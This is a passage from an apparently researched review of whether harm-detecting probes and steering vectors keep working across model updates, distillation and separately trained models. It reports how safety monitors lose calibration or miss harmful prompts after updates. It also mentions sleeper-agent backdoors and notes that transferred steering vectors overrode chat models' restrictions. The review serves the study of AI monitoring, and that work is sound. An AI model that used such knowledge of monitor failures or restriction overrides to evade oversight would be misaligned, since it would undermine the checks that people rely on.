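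The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the text classifier scored 0.640 and the four probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. OR-Bench includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark labels harmless. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of these prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions such as requests for health tips. They also caught only 59 to 81% of the prompts that OR-Bench labels toxic. After transfer to the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

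So the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Tsatsos cites a similar finding by Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical phrasing and did no better than word counts. Some mixture of "this is harmful" and "this sounds harmful" therefore carried over to the successors, and a high AUROC after transfer doesn't measure the proportions of the two. A successor that kept only the second would still object to alarming questions, but it might miss a dangerous request in calm technical language.

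### When frozen probes fail

Duan tested the kinds of updates that companies make to models already in use, on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some updates were quantisations. The others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to add to them. A company can keep these extra weights separate or merge them into the model. A variant called QLoRA trains them on top of an already quantised model. The fine-tuning taught the models to follow general instructions, refuse more safely or remove personal information from text.

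Duan fitted four kinds of probe at six layers, five times each on different samples of the training prompts. He completed 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, update, probe, layer and sample. He counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as an outright failure.

Quantisation did little harm. Between 0.8 and 3.3% of cells had a big drop, depending on the method, and none of the 840 cells failed outright. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% of cells had a big drop, whether or not the extra weights were merged, and 54% did with QLoRA. About one in seven fine-tuning cells failed outright.

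The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for.

| Probe | Typical AUROC before update | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.95 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 28–31% |
| XSTest prompts | 0.99 | 8% | 8–12% |

The last column follows from Duan's counts. Quantisation accounts for only 16 of the 768 big drops, and the ranges allow for any division of those 16 among the four probes. The high-stakes prompts are synthetic, so their row is less informative about real use. Duan calls the last probe "refusal-compliance", but its labels mark which prompts are harmful, not whether the model refuses them.

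The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are less evidence than they appear to be, because they come from four sets of trained weights for each of two models. Merged and unmerged LoRA failed on almost exactly the same cells, as expected, since merging only changes where the same extra weights are stored. But Duan repeated the safety fine-tuning with different random seeds and got similar losses, so the result isn't due to one unlucky training run.

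The information itself mostly survived. In 42 cells, Duan fitted a new probe to the updated model, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. He also repaired the old probe without labels by fitting a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. In a further test, this repaired all 111 cells that needed it. He set a generous threshold, counting a cell as repaired if it recovered half the loss, but the typical results were much better than that. The probe for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When he mismatched the prompts while fitting the mapping, the probe got worse, so the mapping relied on a real correspondence between the two models.

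In the terms of the toy probe, fine-tuning preserved the information about harm but moved the direction that reads it out. Someone still has to notice that the direction has moved. Duan trained a separate model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. It did clearly better than simple averages when he withheld a whole family of updates from its training, but only slightly better when he withheld one of the two language models. With only two language models, he could not learn much about how another would behave.

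### What could reconcile the two studies

Tsatsos and Duan both find that a newly fitted probe works well on the successor. They differ only on how often the old probe still works, and the most obvious explanation is the choice of prompts. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, and Duan's steadiest probe was the one trained on XSTest, with a typical loss of only 0.005 across all updates. Duan's big losses came mostly from probes that Tsatsos never tried.

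This can't be the whole explanation, because XSTest probes can degrade too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, report that Bakker and Louizos tested frozen probes on XSTest after fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models to refuse more. Average AUROC fell by 0.051 to 0.097, although each fine-tuning run used only 256 or 512 examples.

The choice of layer may matter a little. Tsatsos's main results use the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while Duan counted failures at six layers, whether or not they worked well. But Tsatsos also tried a simpler classifier at every layer of every network, and its worst loss was 0.030, so at least for his models, no choice of layer would have produced anything like Duan's results.

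A more promising explanation is that the researchers took activations from different parts of the prompt. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens (words or pieces of words), while Duan used only the last one, and averaging may smooth out changes that affect a single position. Shire and Kim's results give this some support. They normally averaged over all the tokens in the user's message. When they switched to the last position, one update that had barely affected AUROC lowered it by 0.048, though the switch also changed which layer they used. Nobody has compared the two methods with everything else held fixed.

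The probes survived DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples better than they survived a small LoRA, which is a far lighter intervention, so the disagreement isn't just a matter of more training doing more damage. One possible reason is that damage doesn't grow steadily as training continues. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three collections of text and examined it after 25, 100 and 400 steps. For all three collections, the probe's false-positive rate was furthest off target after 25 steps. With one of the safety collections, the harmless prompts' average activations had moved about twice as far from their starting point after 25 steps as after 400. Shire and Kim tested one model with one run per collection, so this is only a hint that brief fine-tuning can be more disruptive than long training.

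In the same nine tests, the typical change in AUROC was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 for Duan's LoRA cells, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap. For now, the safest conclusion is that a representation of harm usually survives fine-tuning and a new probe can find it, but the old probe may not. An auditor would have to test the old probe on each successor, because neither study gives a dependable rule for when the old probe will work.

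### Good ranking, bad alarms

An old probe that still ranks prompts well can fail as a monitor if its threshold no longer fits. Shire and Kim tested how often this happens when developers replace a model. They set the threshold so that a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the new one. They tested 16 updates that developers had released, two of them with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 cases.

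The worst case was the move from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112. That difference of 0.0058 was the largest AUROC change in the 18 cases. All 18 probes would have passed by Duan's criteria.

Both results are possible at once because, as with the toy probe, AUROC stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. In this invented example, each class's scores again form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the update adds 1.3 to every score.

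| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless prompts | 0 | 1.30 |
| Average score, harmful prompts | 2.07 | 3.37 |
| Threshold | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1% | 15% |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 40% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The false alarms multiply because only the top 1% of harmless prompts were above the threshold before, and many more were just below it. Detection improves for the same reason, and in the real Mistral case it rose from 40% to 79%. A company might welcome that increase before noticing that the monitor was also stopping one harmless request in seven.

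Scores can also fall after an update. When Mistral updated its chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the probe detected dropped from 74% to 37%. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so AUROC alone would not have revealed that the probe now missed most harmful prompts.

An update can also stretch the scores, which changes how many prompts cross the threshold but not how they rank. In the example, multiplying every score by 1.5 instead of adding 1.3 would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 6%. Shire and Kim found that shifting and stretching together account for most of the change in false-positive rates. They adjusted the old scores of the harmless prompts to match the average and spread measured on the new model, then calculated how the false-positive rate should have changed. The calculated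 change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of 63 tests, compared with 46 when they allowed for the shift alone. Because the calculation needs scores from the new model, it can explain the failures afterward but not forecast them.

The type of update seemed to matter. The threshold produced at least twice as many false alarms in eight of nine cases that started from a base model, but in only two of nine that started mostly from chat models. The four late training steps tested, which refine a model that already follows instructions, hardly changed the number of false alarms. Shire and Kim caution against reading too much into the contrast because, in the first group, they gave the chat models plain text without the usual chat formatting, which may have added to the change.

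In the paper's fine-tuning tests, training on safety examples moved the threshold's false-positive rate over five times further from its target than training on general instructions did. The safety training also shifted harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe. If this happens more widely, a company could miscalibrate its monitor by making the model it monitors more cautious.

This kind of failure is easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold from the scores. This brought false positives back to within 2% of the target rate in the nine cases that started from a base model, without any new labels. The mapping that repaired AUROC in Duan's tests was less reliable here and often left the false-positive rate well off target. But the new threshold restores only the false-positive rate. In the Mistral case, detection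 ended at 35%, slightly below where it had started. The stored prompts must also resemble the requests the monitor will receive. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even on the same model.

### Other tools and other stages of training

Unlike a probe, which tests one concept at a time, a sparse autoencoder can test many at once. It is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, some of which people can interpret. If a dictionary learned on a base model also describes the activations of the chat model trained from it, much more than the concept of harm has carried over.

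Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues tested a base model's dictionary on its chat version in 2024. They replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with the dictionary's approximation and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary learned on the chat model itself. For the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base dictionary described the chat model poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base dictionaries were 7 to 8% worse at reconstructing chat activations across Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. The old features still mattered in the chat models but became active in different patterns, which the researchers call feature drift.

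Feature drift would be a subtle problem for a restriction. A successor could keep a feature for "weapon" but activate it on a somewhat different range of requests. A dictionary can still reconstruct the activations well in that case, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features mean what they meant in the parent.

Developers of open models also publish checkpoints, copies saved at various points in training, which let researchers follow a representation over time. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) did this for a different property, training a small network to predict from activations across the layers of OLMo-3 7B whether the model would solve a given problem. A version trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 scored an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A predictor that added LoRA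 weights to the model fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between the same checkpoints. So even when the information lasts, whether an old predictor can still read it depends on how the predictor works.

Concepts usually become easier to read with newly fitted probes as training goes on. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes that separate true from false statements in OLMo-3 7B had an error rate of 28.6% early in training and 11.1% in the finished base model, and instruction tuning lowered it further. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the biggest change can come at the start of instruction tuning. The accuracy of probes tracking information from earlier in a prompt rose from 79% to 95% in the first stage of OLMo-2 7B's instruction tuning, then stayed about level through two more stages. Neither result concerns harm, but both fit Tsatsos's finding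 that new probes do slightly better on successors than on their parents.

### Successors that barely changed

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Such a model can discover methods that no human example showed it, which makes it relevant to successors that learn differently from their parents. Tsatsos ran a preliminary test on one such model for each of his four base models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

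That result is almost no evidence about survival, although it looks like the best of all. Tsatsos compared each model's activations with its parent's, prompt by prompt, and the average cosine was at least 0.9998. A cosine of 1 means that the activations point in exactly the same direction, and 0.9998 corresponds to an angle of about one degree. In the distilled models, the average cosines were between 0.79 and 0.96, or roughly 16 to 38 degrees. A probe will work on a model that is nearly identical to its parent whether the representation of harm is robust or fragile, so Tsatsos left these models out of his main results.

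He notes that Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5 to 30% of a model's weights, so his four models may not be unusual. The effect was small in those training runs, but it might be large when a developer trains for much longer or towards very different goals. We don't yet know whether the representation survives that kind of training.

All the successors these studies tested are also small by current standards, with at most 32 billion weights, and share their parent's architecture. Most also started from their parent's weights, which alone may explain why the probes still worked. A 2024 experiment that Tsatsos mentions fits this explanation. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to do harm. A direction that detected the trigger in one sleeper agent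 worked well in others with different hidden goals if they came from the same base model, but did not work in those from a different base model.

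## What carries over between models trained separately?

MacDiarmid's direction failed on a different base model, but this is only weak evidence that the two base models represented the trigger differently, because the direction would probably have failed even if they had represented it the same way. Each training run starts from its own random weights, so the same information can end up in different entries of a model's activation lists. An engineer could shuffle the entries of every list in a network and adjust the weights to match, and the shuffled copy would produce exactly the same text, but a direction from the original network would be useless in it.

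Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on one model work on a separately trained model without retraining. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. Transferred probes for unsafe replies had an average AUROC of 0.497, which is no better than guessing. Transferred probes for multiple-choice questions averaged 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes trained and tested on the same model.

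Researchers can get around this either by describing where each prompt lies relative to a fixed set of other prompts or by fitting a mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

### Describing a prompt by its angles to other prompts

Bakker and Louizos use the first method. They choose k reference prompts, called anchors, and run them through every model. For a prompt x with activations h(x), they measure the angle to each anchor aᵢ:

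θᵢ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (|h(x)| |h(aᵢ)|) )

The list (θ₁(x), …, θₖ(x)) then replaces the activations. It has one entry per anchor, whatever the model's width, and each entry refers to the same anchor in every model. A probe trained on these lists in one model can run on another without refitting. The new model has to process the anchors once, but no new labels are needed.

This invented example has two anchors and three models. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, and model C has an extra dimension.

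| | Harmful anchor | Harmless anchor | New prompt | Angle to harmful anchor | Angle to harmless anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.87, 0.50) | 30° | 60° |
| Model B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.50, 0.87) | 30° | 60° |
| Model C | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1.00, 1.73) | 30° | 60° |

An ordinary probe with weights (1, −1) gives the new prompt a score of 0.37 in model A and −1.37 in model B, so it classifies the prompt as harmful in one model and harmless in the other. It can't run on model C. A probe that subtracts the first angle from the second gives 30 in all three models.

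The angles between activation vectors stay the same if all the vectors are rotated, reflected or scaled by the same factor, but they change if some dimensions are stretched more than others or if every point shifts by the same amount. Anchored transfer therefore works only when two models arrange prompts in roughly the same shape, so its success is fairly good evidence that they do.

Layers are also hard to match between models, because layer 20 of one may do a different job from layer 20 of another. Bakker and Louizos avoid matching them by joining the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring the angles.

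### Detecting unsafe replies in another model

For their safety test, Bakker and Louizos used six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety collection, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations. A separate safety model, Llama Guard, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Using 600 anchors, the probes predicted that label from the model's activations as it wrote the reply. The probes tested by Tsatsos and Duan classify the request instead.

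Each of the six models took a turn as the target. Bakker and Louizos tried each of the other five models' probes on the remaining four, picked the one that did best, and only then applied it to the target. They call this source calibration. To see how much survived, they compare the distance above chance with that of an anchored probe trained on the target itself:

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (own AUROC − 0.5)

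- BeaverTails: (0.864 − 0.5) / (0.949 − 0.5) = 0.364 / 0.449 = 81%
- Toxic-chat: (0.836 − 0.5) / (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.336 / 0.375 = 90%

Transferred probes kept about 85% on average for safety, the lowest of the four kinds of task tested. They kept 88% when predicting whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, 91% when predicting the correct answer to a trivia question, and 99% when predicting which answer the model was about to choose.

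How well a probe transfers depends on the source model. Averaged across all sources, probes kept only 69% on BeaverTails and 84% on Toxic-chat. Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. On BeaverTails, Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 0.829 on Mistral, while Mistral's probe scored 0.429 on Llama, which is worse than guessing.

A company that transfers a monitoring probe to a new model would lose more than the AUROC figures suggest. If it accepts false alarms on 10% of safe replies, a probe trained on the model itself catches 82% of the unsafe replies on BeaverTails, and a transferred probe catches 64%. On Toxic-chat the figures are 66% and 53%. These figures assume a threshold that fits the new model, and Shire and Kim's results show how easily a threshold can fail to fit. The loss grows if the traffic changes along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails in one model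 scored only 0.651 on Toxic-chat in another, though the reverse transfer scored 0.796.

### When the information is there but the probe misses it

Bakker and Louizos then took probes from the original six models and applied them to three models from other families.

| Target | Test set | Its own anchored probe | Transferred probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 | 65% |
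| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 | 73% |

The BeaverTails rows are weak evidence because these models rarely gave unsafe replies to those prompts. A test set of 200 replies contained between two and ten unsafe ones on average, depending on the model. One of OLMo's three test sets contained none, so OLMo's scores come from the other two. Toxic-chat had around 20 unsafe replies per test set, and its results range from almost no loss for OLMo to a substantial loss for Gemma.

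In every row, a probe trained on the target itself does better than the transferred probe, usually by a wide margin. So the targets still had information about unsafe replies that a simple classifier could use, but the transferred probe was fitted to a different arrangement of that information.

Transfer failed most clearly in mathematics. A probe that predicts whether a solution will be correct scored 0.524 when Bakker and Louizos moved it to GPT-OSS, while one trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787. Llama-3.2-3B's own probe worked well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, but probes from the other five models averaged only 0.464.

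Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes transfer better between models that arrange their anchors more similarly, which would help predict which transfers will fail. The correlation with AUROC was only 0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. For now, anyone reusing a probe on a new model needs labelled examples from that model to find out whether the probe works, and they could use those examples to train a new probe instead.

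### From small models to large ones

A successor will usually be more capable than the model it replaces, so transfer from weak models to strong ones is particularly relevant. Bakker and Louizos tested this on three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights. The models answered two-option exam questions from the MMLU collection, and the probes predicted which option was correct.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
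|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe trained on the smallest model scored 0.948 on the largest, close to the 0.960 scored by the largest model's own probe. In the other direction, a probe trained on the 70B model performed close to chance on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's features remain useful in larger ones, while probes trained on large models may rely on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

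Surprisingly, the table shows that the 1B model's probe worked far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. One simple explanation is that the probe mostly detects which option a model is about to choose. Such a probe would usually find the correct answer in the 70B model, which usually chooses correctly, but would do so much less often in the 1B model, which often chooses wrongly. This explanation would fit two other results. Probes for a model's choice transfer almost perfectly, and probes for the correct answer transfer best into the models that answer most accurately. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia test, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer was 0.98.

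If that explanation is right, the result is less encouraging about restrictions on harm than it seems. Exam questions have the same correct answer for both models, and the larger one gives it more reliably. Unsafe replies aren't tied to a shared answer in this way, because two models can recognise the same danger and respond to it differently. Bakker and Louizos ran the scale test only on MMLU, and all three models came from one family.

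### Steering one model with another's vector

The second remedy, a fitted mapping, lets researchers move a steering vector as well as a probe. They run the same sentences through both models and record the activations in two tables, S for the source and T for the target, with one row per sentence. Then they use ordinary least squares to find the matrix M that makes SM as close as possible to T. Multiplying a source steering vector v by M gives its translation, vM, which they add to the target's activations as it generates text.

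Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with three chat models and eleven concepts, including harmfulness, refusal, fairness and happiness, in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. The title refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable networks converge on a common model of reality. For harmfulness, they measured how often a separate classifier judged the target's output harmful.

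| Target | No steering | Target's own vector | Vectors from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 96% | 96% and 96% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 88% | 90% and 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 96% and 98% |

Vectors taken from another model overrode a model's restrictions about as well as its own vectors did. Strengthening a restriction was harder. Refusal vectors made all three models more likely to pick the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, for example raising the rate from 74% to about 89% in Llama 2. But when the models wrote freely, ratings of how strongly their answers reflected refusal changed by at most 0.64 on a 10-point scale, and fell in three of the six cases. The models' own refusal vectors did no better, so the mapping between models didn't cause the weak results. Huang and colleagues tuned the steering strength by hand for harmfulness but left it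 at a standard value for refusal, so the comparison between the two isn't quite fair.

### What a fitted mapping proves

In these tests, Huang and colleagues fitted the mapping on the same sentences that defined the steering vector. That alone could produce much of the agreement between borrowed and native vectors, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the models share concepts than it first appears.

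Suppose a source model has activations (3, 1) for a harmful sentence and (1, 2) for a harmless one, while the target model has (0.2, 5) and (4, 0.5) for the same sentences. A single matrix can map each source point exactly to its matching target point. Because the mapping is linear, it must also map the difference between the source points, (2, −1), to the difference between the target points, (−3.8, 4.5), which is the target's own steering vector. The translation would be just as exact with almost any other source numbers, including random ones.

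The same thing happens with real models when there are fewer sentences than activations in each list, because least squares can then usually match every pair exactly. A mapping between lists of 3,584 and 4,096 entries has nearly 15 million adjustable numbers, too many for a few hundred sentences to determine. If the match is exact and the steering vector is a difference between averages, the borrowed vector will equal the native one regardless of what the source model has learned.

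Seven of the eleven concepts used vectors of this kind, and their results look like what we would expect if this had happened. In Llama 2, steering towards survival instinct with the native vector raised the probability of the matching answer from 33.9% to 60.0%. With the borrowed ones, it rose to 59.95% and 59.97%. Borrowed vectors also reproduced a failure in Llama 3.1, where the native vector for hallucination slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise, from 33.3% to 32.8%. The borrowed ones lowered it to 32.7% and 33.0%.

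The argument applies less strictly to harmfulness. Huang and colleagues represented that concept by the main direction along which the differences between paired prompts vary, rather than by their average. An exact mapping would turn this direction into a weighted sum of the target model's own differences, but the source model would set the weights, so a random source should do worse.

A fairer test fits the mapping on sentences unrelated to the concept. Huang and colleagues also tried this. They fitted the mapping on one concept's sentences, used it to translate the vector for another, and report that steering still worked. This is much better evidence than the close agreement in the first test, because they had not fitted the mapping to the second concept's location in the target model.

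In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) came closer still to separating the mapping between models from the behaviour used to test it. They fitted a linear mapping with an offset between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of general text for the base models and a mixture of general text and chat logs for the chat models. They then computed steering vectors from other prompts and translated them with the mapping. A vector that reduced refusals in one model had much the same effect in the other, in both directions, though each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. On a larger set of multiple-choice tests, the 9B model's answers with translated vectors were highly correlated with its answers with its own vectors.

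This cleaner design supports a narrower claim. Both models belong to one family, and Bello and colleagues state their hypothesis only for models with the same training data and the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. They regard different tokenizers as a major obstacle to transfer between families. They also leave open how large a size gap the mapping can bridge, such as whether a model with 100 million weights could steer one with 70 billion.

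*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, reported successful transfers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that same year, often from a smaller model to a larger one. One task was to switch off backdoors, hidden triggers like those in MacDiarmid's sleeper agents, and another was to change whether the target model refuses harmful prompts. So a learned translation can succeed on the kind of problem where MacDiarmid's unmodified direction failed.

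But Bello and colleagues point out that Oozeer's group mainly used a nonlinear mapping, trained it on the same data that produced the steering vectors, and had mixed or negative results with linear mappings. A nonlinear mapping can reshape one model's activations to match another's, so it can succeed with less similarity between the two models than a linear one would require. Engineers may still find it useful for moving a safety intervention to a new model.

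In all these experiments, the researchers built the mapping from pairs of activations, one from each model, for the same sentence. Bakker and Louizos tried to recover the pairs instead. They took the angles between all 600 anchors in each of two models, hid which anchor was which, and had a program match them from the pattern of angles alone. It matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. A safety probe transferred through the recovered matches scored 0.790, against 0.832 with the true matches and 0.548 with random ones. Some of the shared arrangement must therefore exist before anyone supplies pairs. The shared arrangement was weaker between models from different families, where the program matched only 10.3% of the BeaverTails anchors and 5.3% of the Toxic-chat ones.

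Paired sentences have a limit similar to the problem with the SmartVault's reporter. They establish a correspondence only on text that people chose and both models can process. If a successor draws a distinction that none of those sentences involves, a mapping can fit every pair perfectly and still translate that distinction wrongly.

### The family that did not line up

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) used anchors to steer models, which avoids fitting millions of numbers. They tested one model from each of five families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma) on ten behavioural axes, such as refusal, toxicity, sentiment and mathematics. For each axis and model, they computed a direction from 100 pairs of contrasting prompts.

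To compare these directions, Kim and Han measured the cosine between each direction and each of 300 anchors, after subtracting the anchors' average activations. This gives every model a list of 300 numbers for each axis. They averaged the lists from several source models into one, c, and turned it back into a direction for a model they had held out:

v = c₁â₁ + c₂â₂ + … + c₃₀₀â₃₀₀

Here âᵢ is the held-out model's activation for anchor i, centred and scaled to length 1. The new direction combines these activations, weighting each by how closely its anchor matched the axis in the other models. The anchors are ordinary prompts, so the method requires no examples of refusal or toxicity from the held-out model.

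The directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi lined up well, with an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's average cosine with those four was only 0.19, and some of its directions pointed partly the opposite way. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families, so both averages are favourable estimates.

Kim and Han held out each of the four aligned models in turn and trained probes on the others. On the held-out model, the probes separated positive from negative prompts with an average AUROC of 0.95. Adding a direction reconstructed from other models raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points on prompts from a different collection, whereas Huang's refusal vectors had little effect on free text.

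Not all ten axes measure what their names suggest. The positive examples for toxicity were toxic online comments and the negative ones were news articles, so a probe could score perfectly by distinguishing comments from news. The refusal axis is better designed because it contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones from the same source, though strictly it measures whether a request is harmful rather than refusal. Probes for this axis scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on the four aligned models and 0.80 on Gemma.

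So Gemma still represented the concept. On toxicity, the two-way probe scored 0.93 at ranking Gemma's prompts, but a classifier choosing among all ten axes put none of the toxic prompts in the right class. Other methods work better on this family. Bello and colleagues moved vectors between two Gemma models, and Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes scored 0.936 on the newer Gemma-3. The difference may arise because a few dimensions with very large values can dominate every angle between vectors, and a fitted mapping can shrink those dimensions while an anchored method cannot.

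Gemma still limits how far the result can be generalised. It is a transformer of ordinary size, trained on text and tuned to follow instructions, and nobody designed it to represent concepts unusually. If Kim and Han had tested only the other four families, they would have found them all aligned and had no reason to suspect an exception. One outlier among five is too few to estimate how common such models are, but it shows that a capable language model won't necessarily align with the others.

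### Other architectures

Every language model in these experiments is a transformer, a design in which each layer can update a token's representation with information from earlier tokens. The models differ in width, depth, tokenizer and training data, but much less in how they compute. None of the studies above tried to move a probe or vector into a language model with a different design, such as a recurrent model, which compresses earlier text into a running summary.

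Some older evidence comes from outside this group. As Bakker and Louizos recount, Moschella and colleagues introduced the anchor method in 2023 for encoders, networks that turn an input into a compact description. The method let them connect components from networks with different architectures without further training. This supports the idea that it can work across architectures, but those components classified or reconstructed inputs rather than detecting whether a model was about to give an unsafe reply.

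The least conventional target in the language-model tests was GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Trivia probes worked as well on it as on any other model, with an average AUROC of 0.944 for the correct answer. The maths probe was close to chance, and the two safety probes kept 21% and 73% of their advantage. Bakker and Louizos think the way GPT-OSS routes tokens may have contributed to the maths failure, but its training also differs from that of the other models, and the two explanations can't be separated with results from only one such model.

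## Does a system that still represents harm still refrain from it?

The models that Bakker and Louizos tested sometimes wrote unsafe replies, even though their activations distinguished those replies from safe ones. So premise 4 of the reassuring argument, that a successor with the representation will keep the restriction, needs separate evidence.

### Readable information and information in use

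Suppose three models have the same two activations, one tracking how harmful a request is and the other tracking whether it contains an alarming word. Each model computes a refusal score, g × harm + k × word − 1, where g and k are its weights on the two activations, and refuses when the score is above zero. The harmful prompt has a harm value of 1.2 and contains the word, while the harmless prompt has a harm value of 0.2 and doesn't.

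| Model | g | k | Score, harmful prompt | Score, harmless prompt | Score, harmless prompt with harm raised to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of harm | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Barely uses harm | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Refuses because of the word | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A probe that reads the harm activation works equally well on all three models. Counting refusals identifies the model that barely uses this activation, because it answers the harmful prompt. But the model that reacts to the word passes this test, even though its refusals don't depend on the harm activation, and it would answer the same request phrased in calmer language. To identify that model, researchers have to change only the harm activation, as in the last column.

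They do this with activation patching. They run a model twice, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, define the effect in this way:

effect = m(second run with the copied activation) − m(second run)

Here m measures how much more likely the model is to output one word next than another, such as the first word of a refusal rather than the first word of a helpful answer. In the table, copying the harm activation has an effect of 2.0 in the first model, 0.5 in the second and zero in the third.

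Cheng and colleagues used a faster approximation of this test to trace how steering vectors make three small chat models refuse or comply. They scored every connection between a model's components after the layer they steered. Between 8 and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while a random selection twice as large recovered less than 10%. In two of the models, they also computed steering vectors by three methods. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but worked through largely the same connections. So a large angle between two refusal directions doesn't imply that they drive different mechanisms. However, the experiment traces the effect of an added vector, and a model's own refusals may also depend on other connections.

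### Recognising harm and refusing are separate steps

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the point at which recognizing a harmful request leads a model to refuse it. They recorded activations in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2), first at the end of the user's message and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the start of the model's reply.

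At both points, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other prompts by which average they resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average answered harmless request)

Requests that the model handles wrongly help separate harmfulness from refusal. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the end of the message mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the message and whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt.

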